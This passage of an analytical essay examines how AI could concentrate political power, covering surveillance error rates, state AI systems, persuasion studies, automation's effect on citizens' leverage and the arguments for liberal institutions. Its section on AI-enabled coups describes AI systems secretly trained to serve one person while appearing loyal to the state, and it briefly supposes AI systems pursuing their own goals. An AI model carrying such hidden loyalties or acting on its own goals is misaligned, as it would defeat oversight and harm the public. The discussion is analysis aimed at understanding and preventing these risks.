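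The trade-off between flagging the wrong people and missing real opponents is worst when opponents are rare. Suppose 1,000 of a city's ten million people would organise a protest. A system that flags 90% of the organisers and 1% of everyone else gives the police 900 correct names and about 100,000 wrong ones. If the police raise the threshold so that the system flags half of the organisers and 0.1% of everyone else, the wrong names fall to about 10,000, but the system misses 500 organisers.

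The two researchers expect rulers to tighten controls at sensitive moments and then loosen them suddenly when people object. Their main example is China's "zero covid" policy. Local officials enforced lockdowns rigidly for nearly three years. In November 2022 protesters across the country held up blank sheets of paper, and on 7 December the government announced its largest relaxation of the policy. The researchers also see evidence that the state constantly adjusts how much error it accepts in a registry, begun that year, where major Chinese platforms must file details of algorithms that could influence public opinion or mobilise people.

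The logic is sound, but the evidence consists of examples. Economic strain also pushed China to end its lockdowns, and officials as well as prediction software decided how strict to be. Better technology can make the dilemma much milder. If a new system still flagged 90% of the organisers but only 0.01% of everyone else, it would wrongly flag about 1,000 people instead of 100,000.

When software identifies the wrong people as threats, its mistakes restrain a ruler only if they harm him. A government that wants to frighten a whole group may not care much about accuracy. In Xinjiang, Chinese officials have detained very large numbers of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority, with the help of software that treats ordinary behaviour as suspicious.

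### Six systems in six countries

Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) compare six systems, including the Xinjiang software, in *From Democracies to Autocracies*. They chose AI systems that they could classify as surveillance, predictive policing or information control and that had enough public documentation in English, and they drew them from different kinds of political regime.

They followed each system through ten stages, from the original idea and purchase to testing, oversight and present use. At each stage they looked for features that could support six authoritarian practices:

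- concentrating force in the executive
- weakening oversight
- keeping safeguards that exist mainly for show
- controlling information
- punishing people before they act
- excluding particular groups

Their sources included audits, procurement notices, leaked screenshots and investigative reporting.

| System | Place | Purpose | Main concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety | United States | Reads car number plates | Police give vague reasons for searches, and private owners of cameras face weaker rules |
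| Live facial recognition vans | United Kingdom | Look for suspects in crowds | Operators have wide discretion and no law deals specifically with the technology |
| SlimmeCheck | Amsterdam | Looked for welfare fraud | In tests, it wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often |
| Lavender | Gaza | Identified people for the Israeli military to target | About 10% of identifications were wrong, and analysts reportedly spent 20 seconds on each |
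| Integrated Joint Operations Platform | Xinjiang | Combines police, medical, location and other records | It marks Uyghurs as suspects, using arbitrary signs such as facial expressions |
| Sfera | Moscow | Takes metro fares by facial recognition | Police used it to find protesters and arrest some before public holidays |

The Israeli military says its analysts check each of Lavender's targets against international law. The reports of 20-second checks come from journalists' investigations, as does much of the evidence on the more secret systems.

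The three researchers expected the features to differ greatly between democracies and autocracies, but found worrying ones everywhere. Centralised systems such as Sfera often escaped oversight because they answered to the executive. Flock's cameras, by contrast, have many different owners across more than 6,000 cities, so it is hard to say who is responsible for misuse. Informal sharing also lets federal agencies get around state limits.

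The study can show that democracies use AI in ways that resemble authoritarian practice, but not that the type of government makes little difference. Sania and colleagues looked for harmful features, which they were likely to find in any controversial system, and left features that might prevent harm to later research. Bernard (2026), in *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism*, also observes that six cases are too few to generalise from, and that information control and pre-emptive punishment appeared mainly in the Chinese and Russian cases.

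Governments also responded differently when problems came to light. Amsterdam published its test results and dropped SlimmeCheck after audits found bias. Outside experts evaluated the British vans. Moscow and Xinjiang have kept expanding their systems. But elections did not guarantee openness, since the researchers found more technical detail about the Xinjiang platform than about Flock's cameras. In two of the democratic cases, errors threatened Gazans and foreign residents of Amsterdam, who could not vote in national elections. Voters have less reason to notice such errors, much as British voters had little to fear from hunger in Ireland.

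### Persuading voters

Governments and campaigns can also use AI to change what people think. In a June 2026 preprint, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The donations matter because people often say in surveys, where no money is at stake, that they have changed their minds.

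Hackenburg's earlier experiments, published in *Science* in 2025, help explain why AI persuades so well. They tested 19 models on almost 77,000 people in Britain, covering 707 political issues. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its effect by up to 51%, but tailoring its arguments to the individual added little. The most persuasive models made many factual claims in each conversation, and the methods that made them more persuasive also made those claims less accurate.

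In another 2025 study, by Hause Lin and colleagues in *Nature*, Americans talked with an AI model about the 2024 presidential election. When the model argued for Kamala Harris, likely Trump voters moved about four points towards her on a 100-point scale, several times the usual effect of a campaign advertisement. In Canada and Poland, voters who opposed the candidate the model argued for moved about ten points towards that candidate.

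Participants in these experiments were paid to have the conversation. A campaign has to get voters to start one without paying them, which may be as hard as getting Chen and Yang's students interested in foreign news. Rival campaigns could also use equally good models, so that their effects partly cancel out.

Observed uses in elections have been less dramatic so far. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 cases of AI-generated political content from elections in 2024 and found no intent to deceive in half of them. Venezuelan journalists, for example, used AI presenters so the government could not identify and punish the people who wrote the news. Kapoor and Narayanan thought most of the deceptive cases would have been cheap to produce without AI. Models have improved a good deal since then, so the 2024 elections are a poor guide to what campaigns can do now.

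AI is more dangerous when one side controls it than when rivals compete on even terms. Bernard notes that the Chinese model DeepSeek follows the Chinese government's line on Taiwan and the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. If most people in a country rely on a few such assistants, whoever controls them will have the kind of advantage that the German government had from controlling radio. Unlike radio broadcasts, these conversations are private, so opponents cannot hear and answer them.

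### Deliberation, public services and fact-checking

AI that can write persuasively can also help people find a position they share. In a 2024 study in *Science*, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a system called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Members of a small group each write their opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. The system drafts several group statements, predicts which the members will like best, and revises the winner after they criticise it.

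More than 5,000 people in Britain took part in the experiments. They preferred the system's statements to a human mediator's 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards. The mediators were other participants, not trained professionals, so the system had a fairly easy comparison. Participants also did not talk to one another or have to carry out what they agreed.

Evidence from public services is mixed. The British government gave Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, to 20,000 officials in late 2024, and they reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, though people can easily overestimate the time a new tool saves them. The Department for Business and Trade evaluated its own trial and found that Copilot helped staff write emails and summarise documents. But staff who used it to analyse spreadsheets worked more slowly and made more mistakes, and the department found no evidence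 that overall productivity had risen.

SlimmeCheck was meant to check welfare claims more fairly than caseworkers did using their own judgement. Early tests found bias against foreign applicants, which the developers corrected. But reporters who later examined the data found that in the live trial the system wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. The city could discover the failure only because it had tested the system on real applications before adopting it.

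Voters can also use AI to check what politicians tell them. Full Fact, a British charity, has built software that searches speeches, broadcasts and social media for factual claims and matches them with earlier checks. People still decide whether a claim is true. Fact-checkers in about thirty countries have used the software.

Leaving that judgement to a chatbot has worked less well. Matthew DeVerna and colleagues showed about 2,000 Americans a set of political headlines, some with a verdict from an early version of ChatGPT. The chatbot called 90% of the false headlines false, but it was unsure about most of the true ones and called some of them false too. On average, people who saw its verdicts became no better at telling true headlines from false ones. They believed true headlines less when the chatbot called them false, and believed false ones more when it said it was unsure. Newer models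 make fewer mistakes, but voters still need some way to tell when a confident answer is wrong.

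## If rulers no longer need workers and soldiers

Police cameras and censorship software help governments control people whose work and taxes they still need. AI that can do most of the work people now do, including research, administration and soldiering, could remove that need. If people gained rights because rulers depended on them, as the bargaining claim holds, they may struggle to keep those rights once that dependence ends.

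### A fad or a lasting change

The best-known statement of this worry is *Is Democracy a Fad?*, a 2021 essay by Ben Garfinkel, who studies AI governance in Oxford. He estimated about an 80% chance that a substantially smaller share of people will live in proper democracies in a thousand years than today, assuming people and states still exist.

Part of his argument uses only the historical record. Democracy was very rare for about five thousand years and has been common for about two hundred, and other social trends have reversed after lasting that long. Europeans, for example, began hunting witches in large numbers in the sixteenth century and had almost stopped by the early eighteenth. But other trends have lasted. Christianity and Islam have remained influential for well over a thousand years, and there is no sign that states are disappearing.

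One reader objected that this mixes two base rates. The share of past states that were democratic is tiny, but nobody knows what share of two-century trends later reversed. Garfinkel had written that such trends "often" reverse, which could mean 5% or 80% of the time. He liked the idea of building a database of trends to find out. Its entries for the late Roman Empire would include the rise of Christianity, which lasted, and the worship of Sol Invictus, a sun god, which did not. He warned that historians probably write less about short-lived trends, so even a careful count could make trends look more durable than they are.

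The first base rate may also mislead, because nearly all of those earlier states lived from farming. If industry made democracy possible, their record is a poor guide to industrial countries unless automation takes away whatever industry added. The prediction therefore depends mostly on the causal part of the argument.

Garfinkel draws on Acemoglu and Robinson's theory that industrialists have less to fear from voters than landowners do, and more to fear from unrest. Automation could reverse both. Strikes and draft resistance would achieve nothing if machines did the work and the fighting. Most people would live on welfare payments, so they would vote for heavy redistribution, and the rich would no longer benefit from paying for schools. Garfinkel describes the present as a period between industrialization and automation in which democracy happens to flourish, though he admits that such theories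 are very hard to confirm.

In his review of the research, von Knebel reaches a similar conclusion from a different reading of history. He thinks fear of revolt was probably not the main reason elites gave people the vote, and gives more weight to their need for large armies and educated workers. Advanced AI would weaken all of these motives, so the disagreement matters less here. He also describes how inequality could reinforce itself, because as it grows, redistribution costs the rich more and they work harder to block it.

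### The worked example with automation

The earlier example of a rich minority and a poor majority can show how much automation might change the bargain. Suppose the richest 10% own the machines, and their share of income rises from 50% to 90%. With armed robots and constant surveillance, a revolt would destroy 95% of output instead of 45%, making it hopeless. Assume for now that average income stays at $10,000.

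| | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| Income of a poor person without the vote | $5,556 | $1,111 |
| Income of a poor person after a revolt | $6,111 | $556 |
| Income of a poor person with the vote | $6,543 | $5,062 |
| Tax rate the poor would choose | 44% | 89% |
| Income of a rich person if the poor cannot vote | $50,000 | $90,000 |
| Income of a rich person if the poor can vote | $31,235 | $14,938 |
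| Cost of the vote to the rich | 37.5% of income | 83% of income |

Before automation, the poor would gain from a revolt, and the rich could prevent one by giving them the vote. After automation, a revolt would halve the income of the poor, so they can't credibly threaten one. The rich don't need to concede anything, and a concession would cost them more than twice as large a share of their income as before. In a country that already has elections, each rich person could multiply their income by six by abolishing them, compared with 1.6 before automation.

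Inequality alone makes revolt more tempting, so the threat disappears only because of the assumption about how much output a revolt destroys. If the rich took 90% of income but a revolt still destroyed only 45% of output, the poor would have $6,111 after a revolt instead of $1,111, and even getting the vote would not satisfy them.

Cheap repression matters in the cases between these extremes. If a revolt destroyed 60% of output, the poor would get $4,444 from it. The vote would still prevent a revolt, but the rich would choose force unless it cost them more than 83% of their income. Nobody knows which of these cases is closest to the truth. Von Knebel notes that rebels may also get autonomous weapons. That would give rulers a reason to keep appeasing people, but terrorists would get the weapons too.

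Extending the vote costs the rich less when they are harder to tax. Boix (2021), in *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*, expects AI to make wealth more mobile, because an owner can use digital know-how in any country. If this mobility made taxes waste twice as much as in the example, voters would choose a rate of 44% and the rich would lose 42% of their income instead of 83%. However, data centres, power stations and chip factories are hard to move, so a government can tax them much as it taxes land.

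### If there is plenty to share

Advanced AI would presumably also make the economy larger. If average income in the example rose tenfold, poor people without the vote would have $11,111, twice what they had before automation. Technological progress would then have improved their welfare even though they had lost all their bargaining power.

Growth also reduces the share of income needed to support people who can no longer earn a living. Suppose the government guarantees $6,543 a year, the income of a poor person with the vote before automation, to the 90% of people who own no machines and now earn nothing. Ignoring the waste from taxes, this would take 59% of all income if the average income per person were $10,000, but only 6% if it were $100,000. *We may miss the sweatshops*, an essay in the online magazine The Argument, adds that governments would no longer need to worry that taxes and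 benefits discourage people from working.

That second point could also make the rich more hostile to elections. If taxes wasted only half as much as in the original example, the poor would vote to tax away everything and share it equally, and the rich would lose 92% of their income. So although abundance gives the rich less reason to resist a modest guarantee, it may make them more reluctant to let other people set its size.

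Boix thinks people mind taxes less as they get richer. This may be true of a billionaire's spending on himself, but if people care about the percentage they lose, losing 83% is as bad at $900,000 as at $90,000. Money also buys influence and security, and people compete for both however rich they are.

### The comparison with oil states

In *The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 essay series, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare such a future to a rentier state. They argue that governments and large companies take care of ordinary people because people bring in money and can threaten those in power. If people's work was worth nothing, a government that lived on taxes from AI companies would have no financial reason to pay for schools, even though parents might still want human teachers.

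Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average country of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, in 2022. Oil supplies about 30% of Norway's revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. If taxes on AI companies came to supply as much revenue as oil does in those countries, they would take it as a sign that governments were depending less on workers.

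They expect AI to affect governments more strongly than oil does. An oil state still needs people to run its army and offices, and its rulers have a reason to develop other industries because the oil will run out. A state with advanced AI would not need those people, and its rulers would not have that reason to develop other industries.

But some rulers who do not need their people's work have treated them much better than others. The Intelligence Curse cites Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which had similar resource income per person, slightly above $8,000 a year between 1995 and 2014. Both had been desperately poor in the 1970s, and one autocrat ruled each throughout. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109. *Position* (2026), which proposes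 taxing the units of text that AI models process, is therefore wrong to claim that most people in Oman live in abject poverty.

Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to fear, since rulers who face a credible threat of revolt spend more on welfare. If they are right, automation would make Equatorial Guinea the more likely model. Drago and Laine add that a ruler who grants benefits under threat can withdraw them later, and that AI would help him detect nearly all threats early. But Oman's health services kept improving for more than thirty years after its main rebellion ended in the mid-1970s. The sultan may have feared another revolt or simply wanted his country to prosper.

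Institutions matter too. Masi and Ricciuti (2019), cited in the same essays, found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. This is encouraging for established democracies, although Norway's government, at least, still needed its citizens' work after it found oil.

### Rights without usefulness

Retired people show that a group can keep its rights after it stops working. Governments in rich democracies spend heavily on pensions, even though cutting them would save money. Pensioners vote in large numbers, and most workers have ageing parents and expect to retire themselves, so elections seem to protect pensioners. But this protection works only while governments obey election results, and a jobless majority could not rely, as pensioners do, on the sympathy of workers who expect to join them.

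An established right to vote can disappear quickly, even when the economy depends on the people who hold it. Louisiana had about 130,000 registered black voters in 1896 and about 1,300 in 1904, after the state introduced new property and literacy tests and exempted most white men from them. Black Louisianans had been voting for nearly thirty years, and their work was still essential to the state's farms. They lost the vote because their opponents controlled the state government and the federal government no longer protected them.

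The history of Native Americans fits the bargaining claim better. Richard White described in *The Middle Ground* (1991) how the French and British around the Great Lakes depended on native peoples as trading partners and military allies, and so had to compromise with them. After the War of 1812, Britain stopped supporting these allies against the United States. American settlers wanted land and had little use for its inhabitants, and in 1830 Congress passed the Indian Removal Act. Indigenous groups in North America and New Zealand have special legal rights today even though they are not powerful, as some optimists point out, but most of them recovered these rights only after losing most of their land.

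Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, treats the fate of indigenous societies under colonialism as the closest precedent for the worst outcome he can imagine. In a future he considers extreme and unlikely, the rich no longer need anyone else and dismantle public education and other twentieth-century reforms. He adds that people may stop learning difficult skills once machines outperform them, which would make their work lose value even sooner.

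The persistence of rights is therefore a reason for hope, but most of the evidence comes from places where people kept some other source of power. No country has yet had a working democracy in which nearly all citizens were economically useless, so we can't check how long one would last.

### Losing influence without a plot

Garfinkel, and Drago and Laine, mostly consider what powerful people would want. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that everyone could lose influence even if nobody tried to take it from them. They distinguish deliberate control, such as voting or boycotting a company, from the influence people have simply because firms, courts and armies are made up of people. For example, an official can question an order, and a government has to be careful about harming its police officers' families.

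Each step in replacing these people could look sensible. AI would be cheaper and faster, and a company or country that insisted on human decisions would fall behind its rivals. Companies that profited from automation could spend the money lobbying for laws that allowed more of it. Legislators might ask AI systems to draft bills, and later to explain existing laws. Elections would continue, but officials and voters would understand less and less of what they were supposed to control.

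This account explains how a democracy could decay without a coup or a change in its constitution. Its weakest step is the claim that the owners of AI would lose control. If the systems do what their owners want, some people remain in charge, and a government could still require a human judge or a human vote on important decisions. Kulveit and colleagues reply that AI would work too fast and on too large a scale for people to supervise closely, and that anyone who slowed it down would fall behind competitors. They may underestimate how much other AI systems could help people check the work, but they are right that nobody has tested such checks on a whole government.

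Another reply is that people could live on capital instead of wages. Norway's oil fund is worth more than $300,000 per citizen. Boix suggests giving everyone some capital at birth, perhaps funded by a tax on robots. As adults, they could spend the returns but not the capital itself. Most people would need such help, since the richest tenth of American households own roughly nine-tenths of the shares that households hold.

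Capital gives people an income, but they can still lose influence if they spend that income while others reinvest. Suppose ordinary people own half of all capital and spend everything it earns, while the other half grows by 10% a year. After 25 years, ordinary people would own about 8% of the total, though they would be no poorer. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. People could avoid it by saving more, but only if their income is more than they need to live on.

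Ownership also depends on a government that respects it. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from oil money since 1982. In 2016 the governor cut the payment roughly in half, to $1,022, and the state's supreme court upheld his decision. Alaskans could at least vote him out, but citizens with no power could not stop a ruler from ignoring a law that gave them shares.

### Armies that cannot refuse

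A small group could use AI to seize power before these slow changes are complete. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Today, anyone attempting a coup needs many soldiers and officials to cooperate. On 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Many of the soldiers moved slowly or avoided using force. Legislators climbed over fences to get in and voted to end martial law within three hours of the declaration.

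Robots would hesitate to follow orders only if someone had designed them to. A president could replace reluctant soldiers and officials with AI systems that obeyed only him. An engineer or a foreign spy could secretly train systems to serve one person while they appeared loyal to the state, and armies might adopt them widely before anyone noticed. A few people inside a company or government could also keep exclusive control of an AI far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking and designing weapons.

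In the worked example, the rich as a class decide whether democracy is worth its cost. The coup that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe needs only a few plotters, and most rich people might be among its victims. Fear of having their property seized, which Ansell and Samuels emphasise, could therefore lead many of the rich to defend limits on government. Such a coup could also happen while most people still had jobs, because an army may be easier to automate than a whole economy.

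No one has attempted such a coup, so the case for worrying about it rests on reasoning. An attempt might fail, because plotters would have to trust machines they could not fully test and their opponents might have comparable AI. The three researchers recommend designing AI to refuse to help with coups, checking systems independently for hidden loyalties, and giving several institutions access to the strongest systems. These measures would cost little compared with reorganising the economy, and they would be worth taking even if automation proved slow.

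Older weapons may have had similar effects on political power. The Intelligence Curse summarises work by MacInnes and colleagues on bronze, which was so scarce that only a small elite of chariot warriors could have the best weapons. Iron was much more plentiful, so states could arm large numbers of infantry, and power and wealth became less concentrated. This argument is close to Orwell's theory of weapons and has the same limits. Many armies with iron weapons fought for kings and emperors, so rulers' need for soldiers did not reliably give soldiers rights.

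### Acting before the leverage goes

People could protect themselves in advance, while they still have votes and useful skills. Boix expects established democracies to respond to AI because politicians who ignore widespread hardship lose elections. Wealth has also protected democracies in the past, though the decline of Hungary's democracy makes this less reassuring. Von Knebel cites research by Vanessa Boese and colleagues, who found that development makes a democracy less likely to start declining but doesn't help it recover. Only about a fifth of the democracies that began to decline avoided a complete breakdown.

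Voters may also react late. Carvalho cites a 2023 Pew Research Center survey in which 62% of Americans expected AI to have a major impact on workers over the next twenty years, but only 28% expected such an impact on themselves. Meanwhile, the owners of AI could use their money to prevent reform. Boix reports that the richest 0.01% of American households gave between 10% and 15% of all federal campaign contributions until the early 1990s, and 40% in 2012.

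A country that automated within a decade would have little time to negotiate how to share power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, argues that AI could produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years, and that agreements to share power will be feasible only if people work on them beforehand. Britain, by comparison, took 86 years to get from Earl Grey's reform of 1832 to votes for all men.

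*Position* similarly urges governments to tax AI before they lose the incentive to do so. But later governments can repeal a tax law, and private promises are no more secure. OpenAI once limited how much profit its investors could make and promised the rest to its charitable parent. When it restructured in October 2025, it removed the limits, and the charity received about a quarter of the company's shares. That stake was valuable, but the episode shows that a company can renegotiate a promise to share once the sums become large. Laws about who controls AI weapons and government systems may be harder to reverse than laws about money, because they affect who can change the rules later.

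Most of the world's people have no vote in the countries where the leading AI companies are based. The Argument points out that, after Britain, nearly every country that became rich started with cheap labour in textile factories. If robots make clothes for less, poor countries lose that route, and rich countries lose their main economic reason to accept immigrants. Whoever controls a poor country's government could still sell its minerals without miners, which would make a coup more profitable. Voters in rich countries might share the gains from AI generously among themselves and continue to send very little abroad.

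### How far automation has gone

Employers still need people, but AI may already be changing whom they hire. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found in American payroll records that, after generative AI came into wide use, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to it fell by 13% relative to less exposed jobs. Other economic changes may explain part of the gap. If AI is the main cause, people at the start of their careers are losing bargaining power first.

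Most companies were still at an early stage of using AI in 2025. In *The state of AI*, a survey that year by the consulting firm McKinsey, 88% of respondents said their organisations regularly used AI in at least one part of the business, but only 39% reported any effect on operating profit.

Most income also still comes from work. Kulveit and colleagues put labour's share of American output at around 60% for over a century, while Boix cites a fall from about 64% in the postwar decades to 58% since. By either measure, automation would have to go much further before most income came from owning machines. Von Knebel notes that countries compete for the engineers who build AI, but AI developers may not need a large educated workforce beyond them.

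Machines now do much of the killing in war, but armies remain large. Ukrainian officials estimated in early 2025 that drones caused about 70% of casualties on both sides of the war with Russia. People steered most of these drones, though software could guide some over the last stretch if jamming cut the connection. In July 2025 a Ukrainian brigade said it had captured a Russian position and taken prisoners using only drones and ground robots. Yet that year Ukraine had about 880,000 people in its armed forces, and Vladimir Putin said more than 700,000 Russian soldiers were at the front.

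Russia has attracted many of its soldiers with money. In 2024 the city of Moscow offered new recruits a signing bonus of 1.9 million roubles, about $22,000 at the time. The government needed these men enough to pay them far more than most could earn at home, but they gained no more power over it.

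## Whether open societies and good values would still compete

Even if ordinary people lost their leverage over rulers, free societies might survive by outperforming others. Goldstein, a philosopher, and Salib, a legal scholar, make an unusually thorough case that liberal institutions would still work well. They examine whether each of the standard arguments for markets and democracy would hold in a world with advanced AI, enormous growth and settlements in space.

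They address which institutions would produce the best results, not which would win. So testing the competition claim also requires asking whether an autocracy could get the same advantage without becoming free.

| Argument for liberal institutions | Effect of AI, in their view | Could an autocracy copy the advantage? |
|---|---|---|
| Prices draw out and combine what people know | Combining gets easier, drawing out does not | Mostly, by allowing markets |
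| Markets put goods to their best use | Stronger, because bargaining gets cheaper | Mostly, by allowing markets |
| Competition rewards invention | Unchanged, unless ideas run out | Partly |
| Many voters judge better than a few | Weaker, because individual forecasts improve | Yes, with the same forecasting software |
| Elections make leaders provide public goods | Unchanged | Only if the ruler chooses to |
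| The vote makes promises to the poor believable | Uncertain | Not without giving up power |
| Voters can remove bad leaders and reverse mistakes | Stronger | Not without giving up power |
| Elections and rights let people with different values compromise | Stronger | Partly |

### Could AI run a planned economy?

In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue that AI weakens Hayek's objection that central planners lack local knowledge. AI can turn unwritten know-how into data that an organisation owns, and it can process far more information than any human manager.

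A shop manager may know from experience what sells on wet Saturdays. She can't write all of this down or sell it to the owner, so it makes sense to let her order the stock. Once a model has learned the same patterns from the shop's sales records, head office can order for a thousand shops. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less independence for local managers, and find that the early evidence largely supports this. They also warn that concentrated economic power can lead to concentrated political power.

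A big firm still differs from a planned economy because its head office pays prices that depend on what other buyers will offer, and a rival can take its customers if it orders badly. The shop manager could also run the same model herself, so who makes the decisions depends partly on who owns the data.

Goldstein and Salib accept that AI will get better at combining information, but doubt that it can replace prices in drawing the information out. Someone looking for a flat may not know how much a shorter commute is worth to her until she has to choose between two flats at different rents. In a later essay, Hayek suggested that some of this knowledge does not exist until people face the choice. A planner could offer people such choices and adjust the prices until supply matched demand, but he would then be running a market.

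Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* also objects to the common reading of Hayek, dating back to Oskar Lange, that planners' only problem is receiving information too slowly. Zou, in *AI, Central Planning, and Hayek's Knowledge Problem*, grants that AI improves prediction, logistics and monitoring, and so strengthens the case for some kinds of planning, but thinks Hayek's main argument still holds. Acemoglu (2023), in *Would AI-Enabled Communism Work?*, is more open to the idea that AI could in theory make central planning work, but expects it to have economic and political drawbacks even under a benign planner.

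The reply about prices is convincing for new products and personal tastes, and less so for routine matters such as how much flour a city needs. But an autocracy that used markets, as China and Singapore do, could do well even if planning never worked.

### What markets would do better

Goldstein and Salib argue that even a planner who knew everything could do no better than a market that works properly. Under the usual assumptions of economic theory, a competitive market reaches a point where nobody can gain unless somebody else loses, and a government can make the result fairer by redistributing wealth. Real markets fall short of this, but they expect AI to fix some of the failures.

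Their best example is the cost of making a deal. Suppose a factory earns $100,000 a year from a process that does $150,000 of damage to 5,000 neighbours. The neighbours could pay it to stop, and everyone would be better off. But stopping the process gains only $50,000 overall, so they won't bother if finding each other, measuring the damage and agreeing on shares costs $80,000. If AI agents can do all this for $10,000, the neighbours will make the deal.

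Easier bargaining does less to address concentrated ownership. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that whoever reaches the resources of space first will keep them. Goldstein and Salib reply that trade moves resources to the people who can use them best, and that Standard Oil and U.S. Steel no longer dominate the world despite their huge early leads. However, as they note, the American government broke up Standard Oil, and that remedy requires a state that can overrule its largest company.

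They also expect the cost of discovery per person to fall as the population grows, because everyone can use the same discovery. If new ideas eventually ran out, markets would lose this advantage, but a planner would have nothing to gain from it either.

### What elections would still do

Goldstein and Salib base their argument about public goods on selectorate theory, which the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues developed. It assumes that leaders want to stay in power and spend money on whoever can keep them there. Suppose a leader has $100 million, which would pay for a clean water system worth $30 to each of ten million people. If he depends on 1,000 generals and officials, he can give them $100,000 each, and they will care little about the water. If he needs five million votes, he can give each voter only $20, so he does better to build the water system.

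Goldstein and Salib see no obvious reason for this to change in the far future. But it would change if AI let a leader ignore election results. A president with an army of obedient machines might need the support of only a few engineers, and the same theory would then predict that he would look after those engineers.

They are more cautious about the threat of revolt, which leads rulers to concede the vote in Acemoglu and Robinson's model. Like von Knebel, they think new weapons could preserve that threat despite better surveillance. AI systems with their own goals might even demand a share of the wealth, which would give rulers a reason to bargain with those systems but not necessarily with people.

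The argument from error correction is stronger. Voters only need to know that things are going badly, not which policy is best. Goldstein and Salib think error correction will matter more when the future is harder to predict and when a dictator might live for centuries. But elections protect a society only from mistakes that leave it able to hold another election.

Compromise should also become more valuable if AI systems and altered humans have more varied aims than people do now, and if war between them would be more destructive. But one person, one vote stops working when someone can create voters. In a city with a million voters, whoever could afford to run two million AI copies would win every election. Goldstein and Salib suggest denying votes to AI systems that merely serve a particular person, capping the total share of AI votes, or limiting how fast AI systems can reproduce. They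 would put many of these rules in a constitution so that an ordinary majority could not repeal them.

Goldstein and Salib also reject the comparison between a state that taxes AI and one that lives on oil. The economist Hazem Beblawi, whose work on rentier states their opponents cite, had in mind money from abroad that a small part of the population collects. Domestic owners of AI could threaten to stop production, much as workers can strike, but this would give power to the owners, not to people living on benefits. If one company owned all the AI, Goldstein and Salib think voters would find it politically easy to take its profits. They would be right only while the government could enforce its laws against that company, which might also run the police and army.

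### The comparison with Marx

Goldstein and Salib compare today's pessimists to Marx, who identified real pressures, such as falling wages and concentrated ownership, but could not foresee how liberal societies would respond to them. Nobody in his day could have imagined that jobs like coal mining would give way to jobs like ultrasound technician.

This is a fair warning against forecasts that assume nobody will react to a growing problem. But industrial workers could move into new jobs that machines could not do, whereas advanced AI could do most new jobs too. Most British men also could not vote until the 1880s, so democracy was partly a result of the struggle over industrialization, rather than simply the institution that steered Britain through it.

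Goldstein and Salib reply that people might keep well-paid work even if AI were better at everything, because AI would be busy with still more valuable tasks. For the same reason, a surgeon hires a secretary even if she types faster than he does. They acknowledge that this argument fails if AI and people need the same scarce resources. If using electricity and land for AI were much more profitable than using them to support people, a person's wage might not cover the cost of staying alive.

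The choice of Marx also favours the optimists. A forager who warned that farming would make people shorter and sicker would have been right about much of Europe for thousands of years.

### When good values are a handicap

Even a well-run society might lose to a more ruthless one. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined this possibility in a July 2025 talk, "Can goodness compete?". He worries that intense competition might eliminate good things such as consciousness, pleasure, beauty, leisure and concern for the weak if they turned out to be inefficient.

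Carlsmith separates labour, the values that direct it, and what those values are about, which usually go together today. When parents hire a guard to protect their children, the guard supplies the labour, the parents' values direct it, and the children are what the parents value. Carlsmith thinks human labour will eventually be unable to compete with AI at almost anything. Human values could still compete if AI systems worked for people as the guard works for the parents.

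Getting AI systems to do this reliably may be difficult and expensive, which would help rivals who didn't try. Carlsmith asks what could still go wrong if engineers solved that problem.

Some contests harm everyone in them. Two countries that each spend 10% of their output on weapons may be no safer than if both spent 2%. Both would gain from an agreement to spend less, provided each could check the other's spending. Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about such cases, because technology may make agreements easier to enforce. He is more worried about contests in which good values are a disadvantage, because the side that benefits has no reason to agree to stop.

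His argument depends on the strategy-stealing assumption, which the AI researcher Paul Christiano introduced to debates about AI in 2019. Under this assumption, agents with good values can copy any strategy their rivals use, and so have no built-in disadvantage. The name comes from the mathematics of games. In noughts and crosses, the second player cannot have a strategy that always wins, because the first player could adapt it and win instead. Similarly, someone who wants to create happy lives and someone who wants to make paper clips have the same reasons to save, invent and defend themselves, and they need to act differently only when they spend what they have gained.

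Carlsmith's main counterexample is a group he calls "locusts", who want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. Suppose that burning up a whole galaxy lets them reach the next one 1% faster. Anyone who wanted to live in the galaxy would refuse to copy them. If the locusts started equal with everyone else and burning gave them 1% more growth at every step, they would hold 73% of all territory after 100 steps and more than 99% after 500. Nobody could persuade them to stop, because they value the burning for its own sake.

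Distance might limit the damage, because an attacker would have to send weapons across space while the defenders would already have local resources. Some critics therefore expect that settlers could easily hold whatever they reached first, though the locusts would still reach more unclaimed places. It is also unclear why anyone would create locusts. Carlsmith admits that he can pick the most troublesome rival from all imaginable sets of values, and that bad values may have their own handicaps. He adds that locusts would need intelligence and advanced technology, so their world might not be as empty as it sounds.

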